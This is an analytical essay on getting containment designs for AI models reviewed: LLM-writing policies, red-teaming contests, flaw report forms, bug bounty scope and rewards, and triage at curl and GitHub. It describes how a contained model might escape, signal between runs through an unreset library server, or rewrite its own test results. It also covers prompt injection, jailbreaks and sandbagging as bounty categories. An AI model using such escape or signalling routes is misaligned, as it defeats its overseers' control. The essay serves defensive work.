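Unknown authors now also have to convince moderators that they wrote the proposal themselves. LessWrong, a forum with a lot of AI safety discussion, adopted its *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* in 2025 after a rise in posts that seemed to come from large language models (LLMs). The policy barred first-time writers from using any AI text and required established users to add significant value, vouch for everything and spend at least a minute on every 50 words. In the comments, someone who appeared to be on the site's team said it received four or five LLM-written submissions a day and that they were much worse than the others. A moderator added that being true wasn't enough for a piece to be accepted, because moderators need to be able to rely on submissions without spending much time on each.

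LessWrong's moderators tightened the site's rules on AI-generated text in 2026. *New LessWrong editor also an update to our LLM policy* requires authors to put AI output in labelled blocks. The site automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold on its AI detector, and this now applies to established users too. The moderators said they would lower the threshold.

These figures cover posts on every subject. People have cited the 2025 *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* under several AI safety proposals, but a list of its citations also includes posts about protein intake and the Qing Empire. A citation also doesn't prove that an AI wrote the post.

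The moderators' main reason is that authors should be able to say why they are confident of a claim, and this applies strongly to a safety specification. If a language model supplied assumption 4, a reviewer who questions it may find that nobody ever had a reason for it. *Atmospheric Chemistry and Physics* applies the same principle to critics by forbidding AI-generated comments, because a person must be accountable for each one. Some LessWrong users objected that the rules penalise people who write poorly in English. The 2026 version lets them write in their own language and have an AI translate it directly, which seems a fair answer. Bounty organisers face a similar flood of AI-written reports.

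### The gpt-oss-20b challenge

In August 2025, OpenAI tried to get thousands of outsiders to examine gpt-oss-20b and publish what they found. It had just released gpt-oss-20b as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. Infosecurity Magazine reported a $500,000 prize fund for the contest, which was held on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions.

Participants had three weeks to submit up to five findings, each with reproducible experiments and data files in a set format. They also had to publish a write-up of their methods, threat model and lessons learned. OpenAI wanted previously unreported flaws in areas such as deception, tool misuse and "sandbagging", which means deliberately doing badly on a test. The timetable allowed about two weeks for judging.

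MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that more than 5,900 people took part. In it, MCML, a research centre in Munich, announced that a team led by one of its junior members had placed in the top 20 of over 600. Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software, announced that the panel had put its entry in the top ten. Both were advertising their own success, and we can't tell from either placing whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

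A participant called ndurner won an honourable mention and quoted the jury's praise in *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*. ndurner later corrected a chart in the contest write-up, where a wrong baseline had reversed the direction of one result. The correction appeared in a longer report with the prompts, code and data needed to repeat the experiments. Nothing suggests that the mistake affected the award, but someone who cites only the contest write-up will repeat the mistake. When authors or critics correct their work, they should put a notice on the old version with a link to the correction.

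Two days after the launch, Weedon (2025) welcomed the contest in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* but asked who decides what counts as evidence, which risks are worth addressing, and how the findings affect decisions. Weedon, who has led red teams, pointed out that OpenAI asked for new flaws without making clear which ones it already knew about or had fixed. She also wanted OpenAI to report whether findings led to changes or only to more documentation.

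The public write-ups partly address Weedon's first question, because readers can rerun an experiment and disagree with the judges. They don't help with flaws outside the categories OpenAI chose. In a containment review, the author has even more control, because they write the claims and define the violations. A list of known weaknesses addresses part of Weedon's complaint, but the author should also publish a reason for rejecting each objection they reject.

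### A standard report for flaws

Critics who choose their own format often leave out information the author needs. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre, Klyman and colleagues recommended that people who test AI systems submit standard flaw reports, as security researchers do for software. They wanted a form that is quick to fill in and gives developers enough information to validate, sort and reproduce the flaw. They noted that the relevant details depend on the case, such as whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether somebody is exploiting it.

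The form below applies those aims to containment. It adapts Longpre and colleagues' list of fields and describes an invented flaw involving the software-repair laboratory and its library server.

| Field | Why the author needs it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Number and status | To cite and track the report | Report 7; accepted |
| Reporter | To ask questions and give credit | B. Marsh, network engineer |
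| Date | To establish who was first | 4 May |
| Version | To check the right text | Specification 1.2, with its DOI |
| Part at issue | To see what fails if the critic is right | Assumption 4: wiping the model's machine removes everything a run leaves behind. Claim 2, that no run can signal to a later one, depends on it |
| Kind of flaw | To decide whether to change the plan or the build | Design |
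| Description | To understand the fault | The library server displays its most requested libraries. Nobody resets it, so one run can change what the next run sees |
| Abilities needed | To compare with the threat model | Ordinary library requests, which the model may make |
| Evidence | To reproduce the flaw or check the reasoning | On a copy of the network, requests from one run changed the list in the next in 10 trials out of 10 |
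| Consequence | To judge severity | Runs could coordinate, so agreement between them proves less |
| Harm or misuse so far | To judge urgency | None known |
| Others affected | To warn them | Any laboratory that shares a library server between runs |
| Suggested repair | To save time | Hide the list and reset the server after each run |
| Author's reply | To complete the record | Accepted 9 May; version 1.3 requires both repairs |

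This report does not disprove claim 1, because no data leaves the test network. A critic who had written only that "the library server is insecure" could have started a long argument about claim 1 without ever identifying the real problem.

Fourteen fields is too many for a volunteer with half an hour. The organiser should require only the version, the part at issue, the description and the evidence, and fill in the rest afterwards. A critic who has only read the document can give an argument as evidence.

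### Finding people who can judge the design

The most reliable way to get a review is to ask particular people for one. Pöschl called the shortage of competent referees the main bottleneck in scientific quality control, and Atmospheric Chemistry and Physics' *Guidelines for editors* tell editors to send personal emails if the automatic ones don't secure two referees. The journal extends the discussion period if a paper still lacks two reports when the period is due to end. Someone publishing a containment design can likewise commit to keeping the review open until, say, an expert in virtual machines and an expert in how people get deceived have both replied. It helps if somebody else chooses these reviewers.

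Existing groups are also worth asking for reviews. Carneiro and colleagues found 75 comments from organised efforts, such as journal clubs and graduate classes. Their median length was 426 words, ten times the median for all comments, and all but one contained a criticism, correction or suggestion. Most came from a single project at one institution, so other groups may be less thorough. Still, a containment specification would suit a university seminar on computer security, which needs material to discuss every week.

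Busy experts are more likely to answer a narrow question than "What do you think of our design?", which requires them to read all of it. They could answer "Can anything survive on the library server after we wipe the model's machine?" in perhaps twenty minutes. But the author will ask about the parts they already suspect, so each request should also invite the expert to name a question the author missed.

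A containment author can credit critics with little effort by giving each substantial comment its own DOI and naming the critic in the next version, next to the change their comment prompted. At *Atmospheric Chemistry and Physics*, modellers signed about 20% of their referee comments, twice the rate among experimentalists. Pöschl thought this was because modellers more often suggested ideas they wanted credit for. The journal also lets a junior scientist write a report with a senior one, and recognises both if it accepts the paper. Some critics will prefer to stay anonymous because of their employers, and the author should let them, as long as someone independent knows who they are.

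Finally, the author should promise reviewers a reply by a fixed date and in a fixed form. Six weeks and the three-part answer from the Copernicus journals are reasonable defaults. The author should invite only as many people as they have time to answer. If a careful answer takes two hours, twenty objections will take a full working week.

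## Setting the scope, price and judging of a bounty

Once the software-repair laboratory has built its test network, it can pay people to attack the actual machines. It first has to decide what they may attack, how much access they get, what counts as a valid flaw, how much to pay, who judges, how long the programme lasts, and whether it is open to everyone.

The think tank Rethink Priorities published an early analysis of these choices, which Patrick Levermore wrote in 2023 after interviewing people at OpenAI, Anthropic and the bounty platform HackerOne. It dealt with bounties for dangerous behaviour in AI models, not for holes in containment, and recommended three kinds in this order:

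| Kind of bounty | Who may enter | Prizes | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent group publishes tests for dangerous abilities, and hunters try to show that a model has them | Anyone | $1,000 to $1 million | $500,000 and four months of staff time |
| A company's panel picks the best reports about its own model | Anyone | $100 to $10,000 | $50,000 and six weeks of staff time |
| Vetted hunters test a private system for a week | About 20 invited people | Up to $100,000 | $260,000 and four months of staff time |

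These costs are rough guesses. The staff time estimate for the private test is probably too low, since the items listed under it add up to six months. The private test comes closest to what a containment author needs, because hunters can't attack a boundary from the inside unless somebody gives them access. Its budget allows an average of $10,000 in prizes for each hunter, plus $60,000 for travel, lodging and other expenses. On the same assumptions, a small laboratory that gave five people remote access would need about $50,000.

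Rethink Priorities thought trials were worthwhile but was unsure about running bounties regularly as models became more dangerous, because a bounty hunter might cause the harm they were looking for. It advised organisers to review every year how much access they could safely give.

### Programmes in late 2026

OpenAI launched its public Safety Bug Bounty, one of three separate programmes it runs, on 25 March (OpenAI, 2026). It covers harmful actions by the company's agents, leaks of its proprietary information, and ways to get around its account controls. One category is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that somebody else's agent will read. Jailbreaks are out of scope. The maximum reward is $7,500, and the rules cover both design and implementation issues, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

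OpenAI pays more for jailbreaks that get dangerous biological information out of a model, but only to vetted people who sign a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that made the model answer all ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the top reward and reduced the questions to five. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made this an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000.

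The third programme pays for ordinary security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that OpenAI raised these rewards in November 2026. A critical flaw in a core product now earns up to $30,000 before bonuses. An exceptional one earns up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses.

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Anthropic pays approved applicants up to $35,000 for new jailbreak techniques that get past its safeguards on biology. Google pays up to $20,000 for flaws such as an AI product taking rogue actions or leaking a user's private data. Both Google and OpenAI's public programme exclude jailbreaks.

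Gray Swan, a security company that tests models for the large AI developers, runs contests instead of a standing bounty. Its largest so far opened on 20 October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes for prompt injection, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it, and Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios weekly until 2 November.

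None of these programmes is mainly about containment, though OpenAI's security bounty comes closest. Under an older version of its rules, OpenAI paid nothing for running code inside ChatGPT's sandbox, which is an intended feature, but asked for proof from anyone who claimed to have run code outside it. An escape could presumably earn a reward as an ordinary security flaw. Gray Swan uses its own staff and outside firms, not the contest, to check whether anything can escape from its test environments.

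Google's kvmCTF pays for escapes from KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. A hunter starts inside a virtual machine and tries to break into the computer running it. When Google opened the programme in 2024, it offered $250,000 for a full escape. A laboratory that builds its boundary on KVM benefits without paying anything. But kvmCTF doesn't reward anyone for passing signals through the laboratory's library server or hiding code in a repaired program, so the laboratory has to pay for those flaws itself.

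### Target and access

A hunter who breaks through the real network's defenses while a capable model is running on it could let the model out. It is safer to have hunters attack a copy of the network with no model in it. A hunter then takes the model's place, as in the red-team events that Babcock and colleagues proposed.

The drawback is that a copy may lack the original's mistakes. Hunters who attacked a faithful copy of the environment Anthropic had planned would not have found the machines that were online by mistake. The laboratory should also let hunters inspect the real machines' settings, or attack those machines when no model is on them.

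If the laboratory does put a model in the target, it can borrow two rules from Gray Swan. A person must operate each agent under test, and the organisers bar anyone who ignores an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't.

Rethink Priorities expected hunters to find more flaws if a company gave them extra tools or inside information, but warned that secrets could leak. Ordinary public access costs the company almost nothing, so most bounties offer only that.

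For a containment author, the threat model is a better guide. Claim 1 is supposed to hold against a model that has read the specification and has an ordinary user's rights, so hunters should start with both. Hunters with less access might miss flaws that the model would find, and the author could fairly dismiss any flaw that requires more access to exploit. Hunters who start outside the network would spend their time breaking in, which doesn't test whether a model inside could get out.

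### What counts as a valid flaw

An organiser can pay for a result defined in advance or let a panel decide which reports are valuable. People who had run AI prizes told Rethink Priorities that precise criteria attract stronger entrants. That seems right, because an expert with other work is unlikely to spend weeks on an entry that a panel may reject for unpredictable reasons.

Panels are easier to set up. OpenAI used one for its 2022 ChatGPT Feedback Contest, which drew 1,500 entries for 20 prizes of $500 in credits. One researcher felt that none of the entries had usefully changed the views of OpenAI's researchers, and wanted future entrants to send several examples of the same problem.

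An author who has numbered the design's claims and defined a violation of each has already set most of the bounty's scope, since a valid flaw is a violation of one of those claims. But a bounty limited to those claims can't reward people for finding problems the author overlooked, such as a model that rewrites its own test results. The author should add a smaller prize, judged by a panel, for serious flaws that violate no claim. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty similarly allows for unlisted flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a clear fix.

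According to its rules, OpenAI's security bounty excludes jailbreaks because engineers can't fix them one by one like ordinary bugs, and dealing with them often takes substantial research. Many containment flaws are easier to fix. An engineer can reset a library server or correct a wrong setting in an afternoon. Containment is therefore better suited to bounties than much of the model behaviour that companies already pay people to report. The main obstacle is probably access, since a company's test network is usually private.

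### A failure in one run out of 200

Under the Safety Bug Bounty, a prompt injection attack must work at least half the time. OpenAI's announcement applies this requirement only to prompt injection and data theft through it, whereas the forum post applies it to every report.

A containment bounty with the same rule would miss serious flaws. Suppose the model gets data out of the network in one run out of 200. At 10,000 runs a day, that happens about 50 times a day. The rule would reject this flaw but accept one that appears in half the runs of a test the laboratory does twice a week, or about once a week.

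The rule also becomes stricter as models improve. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes an attack method that fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time but works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. A hunter could have claimed a reward for it on the older model but not on the newer one. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of direct attempts by the company's automated attacker. That figure is an average, so a few attacks may still work often, but most evidently don't.

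Organizers have good reasons to require that a flaw recur. A single bad answer may be chance, as the judges of the OLMo bounty repeatedly told participants, and rare flaws take many runs to check. If a flaw appears in half of runs, ten runs will show it at least once with 99.9% probability. If it appears once in 200 runs, the judge needs about 600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. After a repair, the judge needs about 600 more runs without the flaw to be similarly confident that the repair worked.

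OpenAI cares about this because the programme's goal is "to reward for bug fixes", as the company puts it in a quote in ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*. Its rules are also less rigid than the 50% figure suggests. According to the forum post, OpenAI accepts "partial or probabilistic exploits" with a high impact if the researcher shows that the result wasn't a fluke, so someone who finds a rare but severe flaw might be paid, though payment isn't guaranteed.

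A containment author can do better by tying the standard to the claim. For an absolute claim such as claim 1, a single leak meets the standard, however rare such leaks are, as long as the laboratory's own recorder captured it.

If the claim allows a certain rate of failure, hunters should report how many runs they made as well as how many failed. Suppose the claim is that fewer than one run in 1,000 will leak. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, a hunter who made 1,000 runs would see five or more leaks in only about one in 270 experiments. Five leaks would therefore be strong evidence against the claim. Hunters have to fix the number of runs in advance, because otherwise they could keep going until they had a lucky streak and then stop.

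The size of the reward can depend on how often the flaw would occur in normal use and how much harm it would do each time.

### Working out the reward

A hunter breaks even if

reward = hours × hourly rate ÷ chance of being paid

Suppose a search takes 40 hours, the hunter's time is worth $100 an hour, and the hunter has a 10% chance of making the first valid report. The work costs $4,000, so the reward has to be $40,000 for the hunter to break even on average.

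Most actual payments are far smaller. Quinn, in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, reported a few days after the launch that two safety reports had earned an average of $500. The older security programme had paid for 417 flaws, with an average of $590.95 over the previous three months. By June 2026 the safety programme's average payment was $250, the minimum it pays, according to the forum post. Even finding a way to read people's private chats earned the firm Parameter Labs only $5,000, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità*.

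The table shows how likely success would have to be for 40 hours of work to pay off at each price.

| Reward | Amount | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI safety programme, average by June 2026 | $250 | Can't break even |
| OpenAI security programme, average in early 2026 | $591 | Can't break even |
| Parameter Labs' payment | $5,000 | 80% |
| OpenAI safety programme, maximum | $7,500 | 53% |
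| Google's AI programme, maximum | $20,000 | 20% |
| OpenAI security programme, critical flaw before bonuses | $30,000 | 13% |
| Anthropic's jailbreak programme, maximum | $35,000 | 11% |
| OpenAI biology programme | $50,000 | 8% |
| OpenAI security programme, maximum with bonuses | $172,000 | 2% |
| kvmCTF, full escape in 2024 | $250,000 | 2% |

If the reward is $591 and the chance of success is 10%, a search is worth a hunter's time only if it takes 35 minutes or less. Rewards of that size will buy flaws that people come across by accident or find quickly, but they won't pay for a long search. A high maximum doesn't change this much. OpenAI raised its top security reward to $100,000 in 2025 (Abdullahi, *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*), but the average reward a year later was still under $600.

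The November 2026 increase also applies to more ordinary findings. The midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* describes an example from OpenAI in which the reward for a one-click account takeover rises from $6,500 to $51,577, including bonuses. No one had received that sum when OpenAI published the example. One bonus adds 15% for a high-quality report with reproducible proof, which is worth copying because good proof saves the judges time.

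An organiser can also attract hunters by improving their odds. The 10% chance in the example might be the product of a 50% chance that a flaw exists, a 50% chance of finding it, an 80% chance of reporting it first and a 50% chance that the judge accepts the report. If the organiser spent an afternoon defining a violation more clearly, and this raised the last figure to 80%, the overall chance would rise to 16% and the break-even reward would fall by $15,000 to $25,000.

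There is much less evidence on how hunters respond to higher rewards. Rethink Priorities divided HackerOne's payments by its registered users and got about $50 per user, while the ChatGPT Feedback Contest cost about $7 per entry. Small prizes can therefore attract many people, but these figures don't measure how hard those people worked. Fewer than 1% of HackerOne's accounts had ever earned a cash prize, and its users have repeatedly told the company that learning new skills motivates them more than money.

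Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* describes a security engineer who started entering challenges on Gray Swan's platform for fun and earned $10,000 over nearly a year. He entered more than 1,000 challenges, so he averaged less than $10 for each.

Rethink Priorities also cites a 2013 study by Finifter and colleagues, who tentatively suggested that the way a programme pays affects which types of flaw people find. OpenAI's latest bounty increase could provide better evidence if the company publishes how many valid reports it received before and after. But OpenAI introduced loyalty bonuses at the same time, so their effect would be hard to separate from that of the higher bounties.

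Paying the same amount for every successful attack can reward repetition. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained one copy of a small model on 7,132 working attacks found by one automated tool, and another copy on 4,282 found by a second tool. They then tried new attacks on 40 tasks chosen because they were easy to break. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 19 tasks and the other on 11. The researchers thought the tools had mostly reworded a few tricks.

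This was a small test of software, and people may behave differently, but hunters who earn the same for every variation have the same incentive. The laboratory should pay the full reward for the first report of each cause and much less for variations. If three hunters send data out through the library server in different ways, their reports count as one flaw if a single repair stops all three.

### Judge, length and entry

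The laboratory's own staff can judge quickly because they know the system, but they may be reluctant to admit that it failed. An outside judge is more credible. Gray Swan (2025) announced that the British and American governments' AI safety institutes would help judge a 2025 contest with a $170,000 prize pool. A small laboratory probably can't get a government institute to judge, but it could ask two university engineers.

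Where possible, an automated test should determine whether a claim has been broken. If the recorder at the outer edge of the network captures data that shouldn't have left, claim 1 is false, whatever anyone thinks of the hunter's method. The human judges can then concentrate on rating severity, identifying duplicate reports, and assessing flaws that violate no claim.

A short programme lets the laboratory set aside staff to answer reports and make repairs. Anthropic kept one of its jailbreak programmes open for only about a week in May 2025, according to the forum post. A continuous programme can catch mistakes that arise later, which matters for containment because an engineer can change a setting at any time. A laboratory could run an intensive programme for the first build and after each major change, with a smaller standing reward in between. OpenAI similarly plans short campaigns within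 its security bounty that pay extra for flaws in newly launched features.

Open entry brings in people whom the organiser would not have thought to invite. The best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Invited entry makes it easier to give people access to private systems and produces fewer worthless reports. But the organiser has to know whom to invite, and Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot.

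The company Gray Swan runs public contests that anyone can enter, and invites the best performers to work on real tests. A containment designer could do the same by publishing a simplified network with a few deliberate holes and inviting whoever finds them to attack the full copy.

The laboratory's bounty on claim 1 might then read:

> Twelve invited hunters may attack a copy of the network described in version 1.3 of the specification for four weeks. Each hunter starts on the model's machine with an ordinary user's rights. We will pay $40,000 for the first report of each separate cause of a violation of claim 1. One violation is enough if the recorder at the outer edge of the network captures it. We will pay $2,000 to $10,000 for other flaws that would make our test results unreliable. Two engineers from outside the laboratory will judge these flaws and give written reasons. Anyone who defeats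 one of our repairs within 60 days will receive half the original reward.

The laboratory has to be able to pay several of these rewards at once. If it has only $40,000, it should lower the rewards or narrow the scope before it starts, because hunters who discover that the money has run out won't come back.

### Objections to the current programmes

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* argues that existing bounties are too narrow and unambitious. It mainly criticises OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which had paid for only six flaws by June 2026. OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepts or rejects, so outsiders can't tell whether the count is low because its models are robust, because too few people know about the programme, or because the company is avoiding payment. The post considers robust models the most likely explanation.

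The post also calls the 50% rule far too demanding, since a terrorist who wants help with a weapon needs a jailbreak to work only once. It proposes lower thresholds, higher top rewards, rewards for jailbreaks that reveal dangerous information, and a way for people without a track record to take part. It also recommends that companies publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, and suggests that a language model could do some of the grading.

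Some of these criticisms have reasonable answers. The post dates the programme to July 2025, but OpenAI launched it publicly in late March 2026, so the public had been sending reports for about ten weeks rather than eleven months. OpenAI does pay for dangerous biological jailbreaks, but through a separate private programme, and it has since doubled that reward. It can't fix other jailbreaks individually, which is a fair reason to exclude them. A programme that paid for any single bad answer would also receive an enormous number of reports, because anyone can ask a chatbot the same question a thousand times and report the worst reply.

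Robust models only partly explain the six payments. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models in an earlier Gray Swan contest on prompt injection, and that every model failed at least once. But many attacks that succeed occasionally would fail a 50% test, so a company could have breakable models and still receive few reports that meet its rules. By comparison, people found 14 flaws within 24 hours of the launch of OpenAI's first security bounty in 2023 (Pringle, 2023, *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'*).

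The complaint about secrecy is the strongest, and OpenAI could resolve it with little effort. It could publish the number of reports it received, its reasons for rejecting them and a few anonymous examples without helping attackers much. The higher rewards of November 2026 don't address the post's complaints, because they apply to the security programme, not the safety one.

Having a language model grade the reports is a weaker proposal, at least for containment, because a bounty hunter who can deceive the model inside the box can probably deceive a similar model that reads the reports. A model might still be useful for spotting duplicate reports before a person looks at them.

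### Hiring a red team

Instead of offering a reward, the laboratory can hire a red team under a contract that specifies four things:

- Skills. The team might need one expert in virtual machines, one in networks and one in how people get deceived.
- Time, in hours of actual testing. "A thorough assessment" could mean two days.
- Access, including accounts, documents and whether the team may touch the real machines.
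- Retesting. The same people return after the repairs and try the old attacks again, with variations.

Retesting repairs is easy to forget and hard to get from a bounty, because a hunter who has been paid has no duty to return. It matters because repairs can fail, and attackers got past official repairs to TLS more than once. The sample terms partly make up for the lack of retesting by offering a bonus for defeating a repair.

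At the break-even price, a bounty costs as much on average as hiring. A 10% chance of $40,000 is worth $4,000, the cost of 40 hours of an engineer's time. With a bounty, though, the hunter takes the risk of finding nothing. A hunter who makes ten such searches has a 35% chance of earning nothing from 400 hours of work, so many will want more than the break-even reward. Some hunters work for much less because they enjoy it or want to learn, and the organiser pays nothing for their failed attempts.

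Three experts hired for 80 hours each would cost $24,000 at the same rate, and specialist firms may well charge more. The laboratory would get a record of everything the experts tried, including what didn't work. A bounty usually produces no such record, so it is hard to say what an unclaimed reward proves.

Hired teams also have weaknesses. The laboratory chooses them, sets their scope and decides whether to hire them again, so they have some reason not to embarrass it. Adam Gleave, chief executive of the AI safety organisation FAR AI, told Rethink Priorities that avoiding bad incentives was one of the largest benefits of bounties. Three people will also have fewer ideas than a crowd, and the laboratory may not know which skills it needs until someone it would not have thought to hire finds a flaw.

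OpenAI uses both. In 2025 it engaged the security firm SpecterOps to continuously simulate attacks on its systems. In November 2026 it announced the higher bounties and a partnership in which researchers from another firm, Cathedral Systems, will test its infrastructure, as TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* reported.

A small laboratory should generally hire a red team before it offers a bounty. Alex Rice, a founder and technology chief of HackerOne, told Rethink Priorities that too many organisations expect a bounty to solve their security problems, when it works better as one layer towards the end of the process. Otherwise, the laboratory may pay $40,000 for a wrong setting that a hired engineer would have found on the first morning. But once the red team has removed the easy flaws, hunters are less likely to find anything. If their chance falls from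 10% to 5%, the break-even reward for the same 40 hours rises to $80,000.

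## Handling reports, secrecy and legal risk

Suppose a bounty hunter reports to the laboratory that she got data out of the test network through the library server. The laboratory has to decide whether she is right, how much it owes her and what to tell everyone else. It also has a stake in the answers, because if she is right, claim 1 is false.

### From arrival to publication

Her report goes through eight steps:

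1. Receipt. A member of staff replies that a person has read the report, and logs the time. A laboratory that wants a short list of flaws could simply not reply, so the submission form should also send a copy to the two outside judges.
2. Reproduction. An engineer runs her script on a fresh copy of the network, and the recorder at the outer edge captures the data. An engineer who hopes to see nothing may give up after one failed run, so the hunter should be able to watch and ask for another.
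3. Check for duplicates. The engineer looks for an earlier report with the same cause. Finding one would save the laboratory $40,000, so it should have to show her a dated copy.
4. Severity. The outside judges decide how much harm the flaw could do. If the author decided, a serious leak might become a "minor configuration issue".
5. Payment. The published terms fix the sum, and a third party who already holds the money pays it when the judges say so. Otherwise the author could delay payment to keep her quiet.
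6. Repair. The author chooses the repair because they know the system best. They may be tempted to reword claim 1 instead of closing the channel, so the judges should confirm that the network itself has changed.
7. Retest. The hunter and an engineer who didn't make the repair both attack it. An author who tests alone may run only the original script, which even a poor repair will stop.
8. Publication. The report comes out on a date the laboratory set when it arrived. If publication needs the author's approval instead, it may never happen.

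Triage means reproducing reports, spotting duplicates and rating severity. The best public record of how it works comes from curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, which has billions of installations. The project paid for reports from April 2019 until 31 January 2026. Daniel Stenberg, who leads it, counts 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*.

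*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes a security team of seven experienced maintainers. On average, one of them replied to a new report within an hour. Assessing the report took from hours to several days. The team set the severity together with the reporter, who normally rated the flaw several degrees worse than the team did, and the team sometimes overruled the reporter.

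curl has since made its own ratings easier to challenge. Stenberg (2026), in *Scrutinize our assessments*, explains that less serious reports now sit on a public page, each with a label showing whether the team is still assessing it, has rated it low or medium, or doesn't consider it a vulnerability. Anyone can argue for a different label. Under the disclosure policy published by curl, the project also makes every report public once it has dealt with it, whether or not the report was valid.

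The maintainers still have the last word, but outsiders can check their decisions. In November 2026 Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that searches open-source software for security flaws, sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the curl team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three more weren't bugs, and one was so wrong that its suggested fix would have created the flaw it described. But curl was also gradually raising its threshold for what counts as a vulnerability, partly because its maintainers had too much to do. Maintainers can therefore give flaws lower ratings because they are overworked, as well as because they are embarrassed.

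A containment team should be careful about copying curl's threshold for accepting flaw reports. Stenberg wants to reject more flaws that appear only when someone combines options in ways no real application would. That is reasonable for a file-transfer tool, but in a contained system the model chooses the combinations and may well try unusual ones.

### What 500 reports cost

If 500 reports arrive and each takes 30 minutes to triage, one person would need 250 hours, or more than six working weeks, to get through them. If 5% of the reports are valid, that is 10 hours of triage for each of the 25 valid reports. In general, the triage time per valid report is the time per report divided by the share of reports that are valid.

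Thirty minutes is an optimistic estimate for handling a report. Stenberg wrote in 2025 that each report to curl occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours apiece, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total.

| Hours per report | Share valid | Total for 500 reports | Hours per valid report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 250 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 250 | 3.3 |
| 1.5 | 5% | 750 | 30 |
| 1.5 | 15% | 750 | 10 |
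| 12 | 5% | 6,000 | 240 |

Better reports can increase the total work. If the valid share triples but each report takes three times as long to check, reviewers still spend 10 hours per valid report, and their total time rises from 250 hours to 750. Something like this seems to have happened at curl, where Stenberg finds that good reports take longer to assess than bad ones.

Producing reports has become very cheap. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, quotes an example from the security vendor Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000 in engineers' time. Contrast Security has an interest in making rival tools look expensive, but the arithmetic is right if engineers cost about $72 an hour.

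### The end of curl's bounty

For years, more than 15% of the reports to curl described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the figure fell below 5%. By mid-2025, about a fifth of submissions were what Stenberg calls "AI slop", confident reports of flaws that didn't exist. Reports by people had become worse too, and he felt that many reporters would argue endlessly for a reward but wouldn't help fix the problem. curl stopped paying rewards in order to remove the incentive for bad reports.

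It is unclear how much the payments contributed to curl's problem. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that their report volume had stayed flat or declined slightly. Stenberg still suspected that payment was a large part of the explanation, but said he didn't know why curl suffered more than the others.

Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, reports that by April the worthless submissions had gone and 15–16% of reports were valid again, but reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, with no reward on offer. In *New problem*, an article in the Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen, Stenberg gives better AI tools as the main reason for the improvement, and maintainers of other projects saw the same change. So ending the bounty may have removed some of the worthless reports, but it clearly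 didn't reduce the load.

### GitHub's two tiers

GitHub, the code-hosting company, kept its bounty programme but changed who gets the most money. Earlier in 2026 it complained of a sharp rise in reports with no working proof, or with attacks that failed when checked. It began to require reporters to demonstrate real harm and to reward minor findings with merchandise instead of cash. In July, GitHub (2026) announced that its queue of reports was still growing and that it would split the programme in two from the 27th.

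| Severity | Public programme | Invited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

GitHub cut its public bug bounty rewards by at least half at every severity level, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A researcher earns an invitation to the VIP tier with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low ones. A newcomer without a good record on HackerOne may send up to four reports while building that record.

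The new terms sensibly reward people who keep finding serious flaws, but a stranger who finds a critical flaw earns a third of what an insider would. GitHub gave no figures for its queue or for the share of valid reports, so outsiders can't yet judge whether the change has worked.

### Ways to reduce the load

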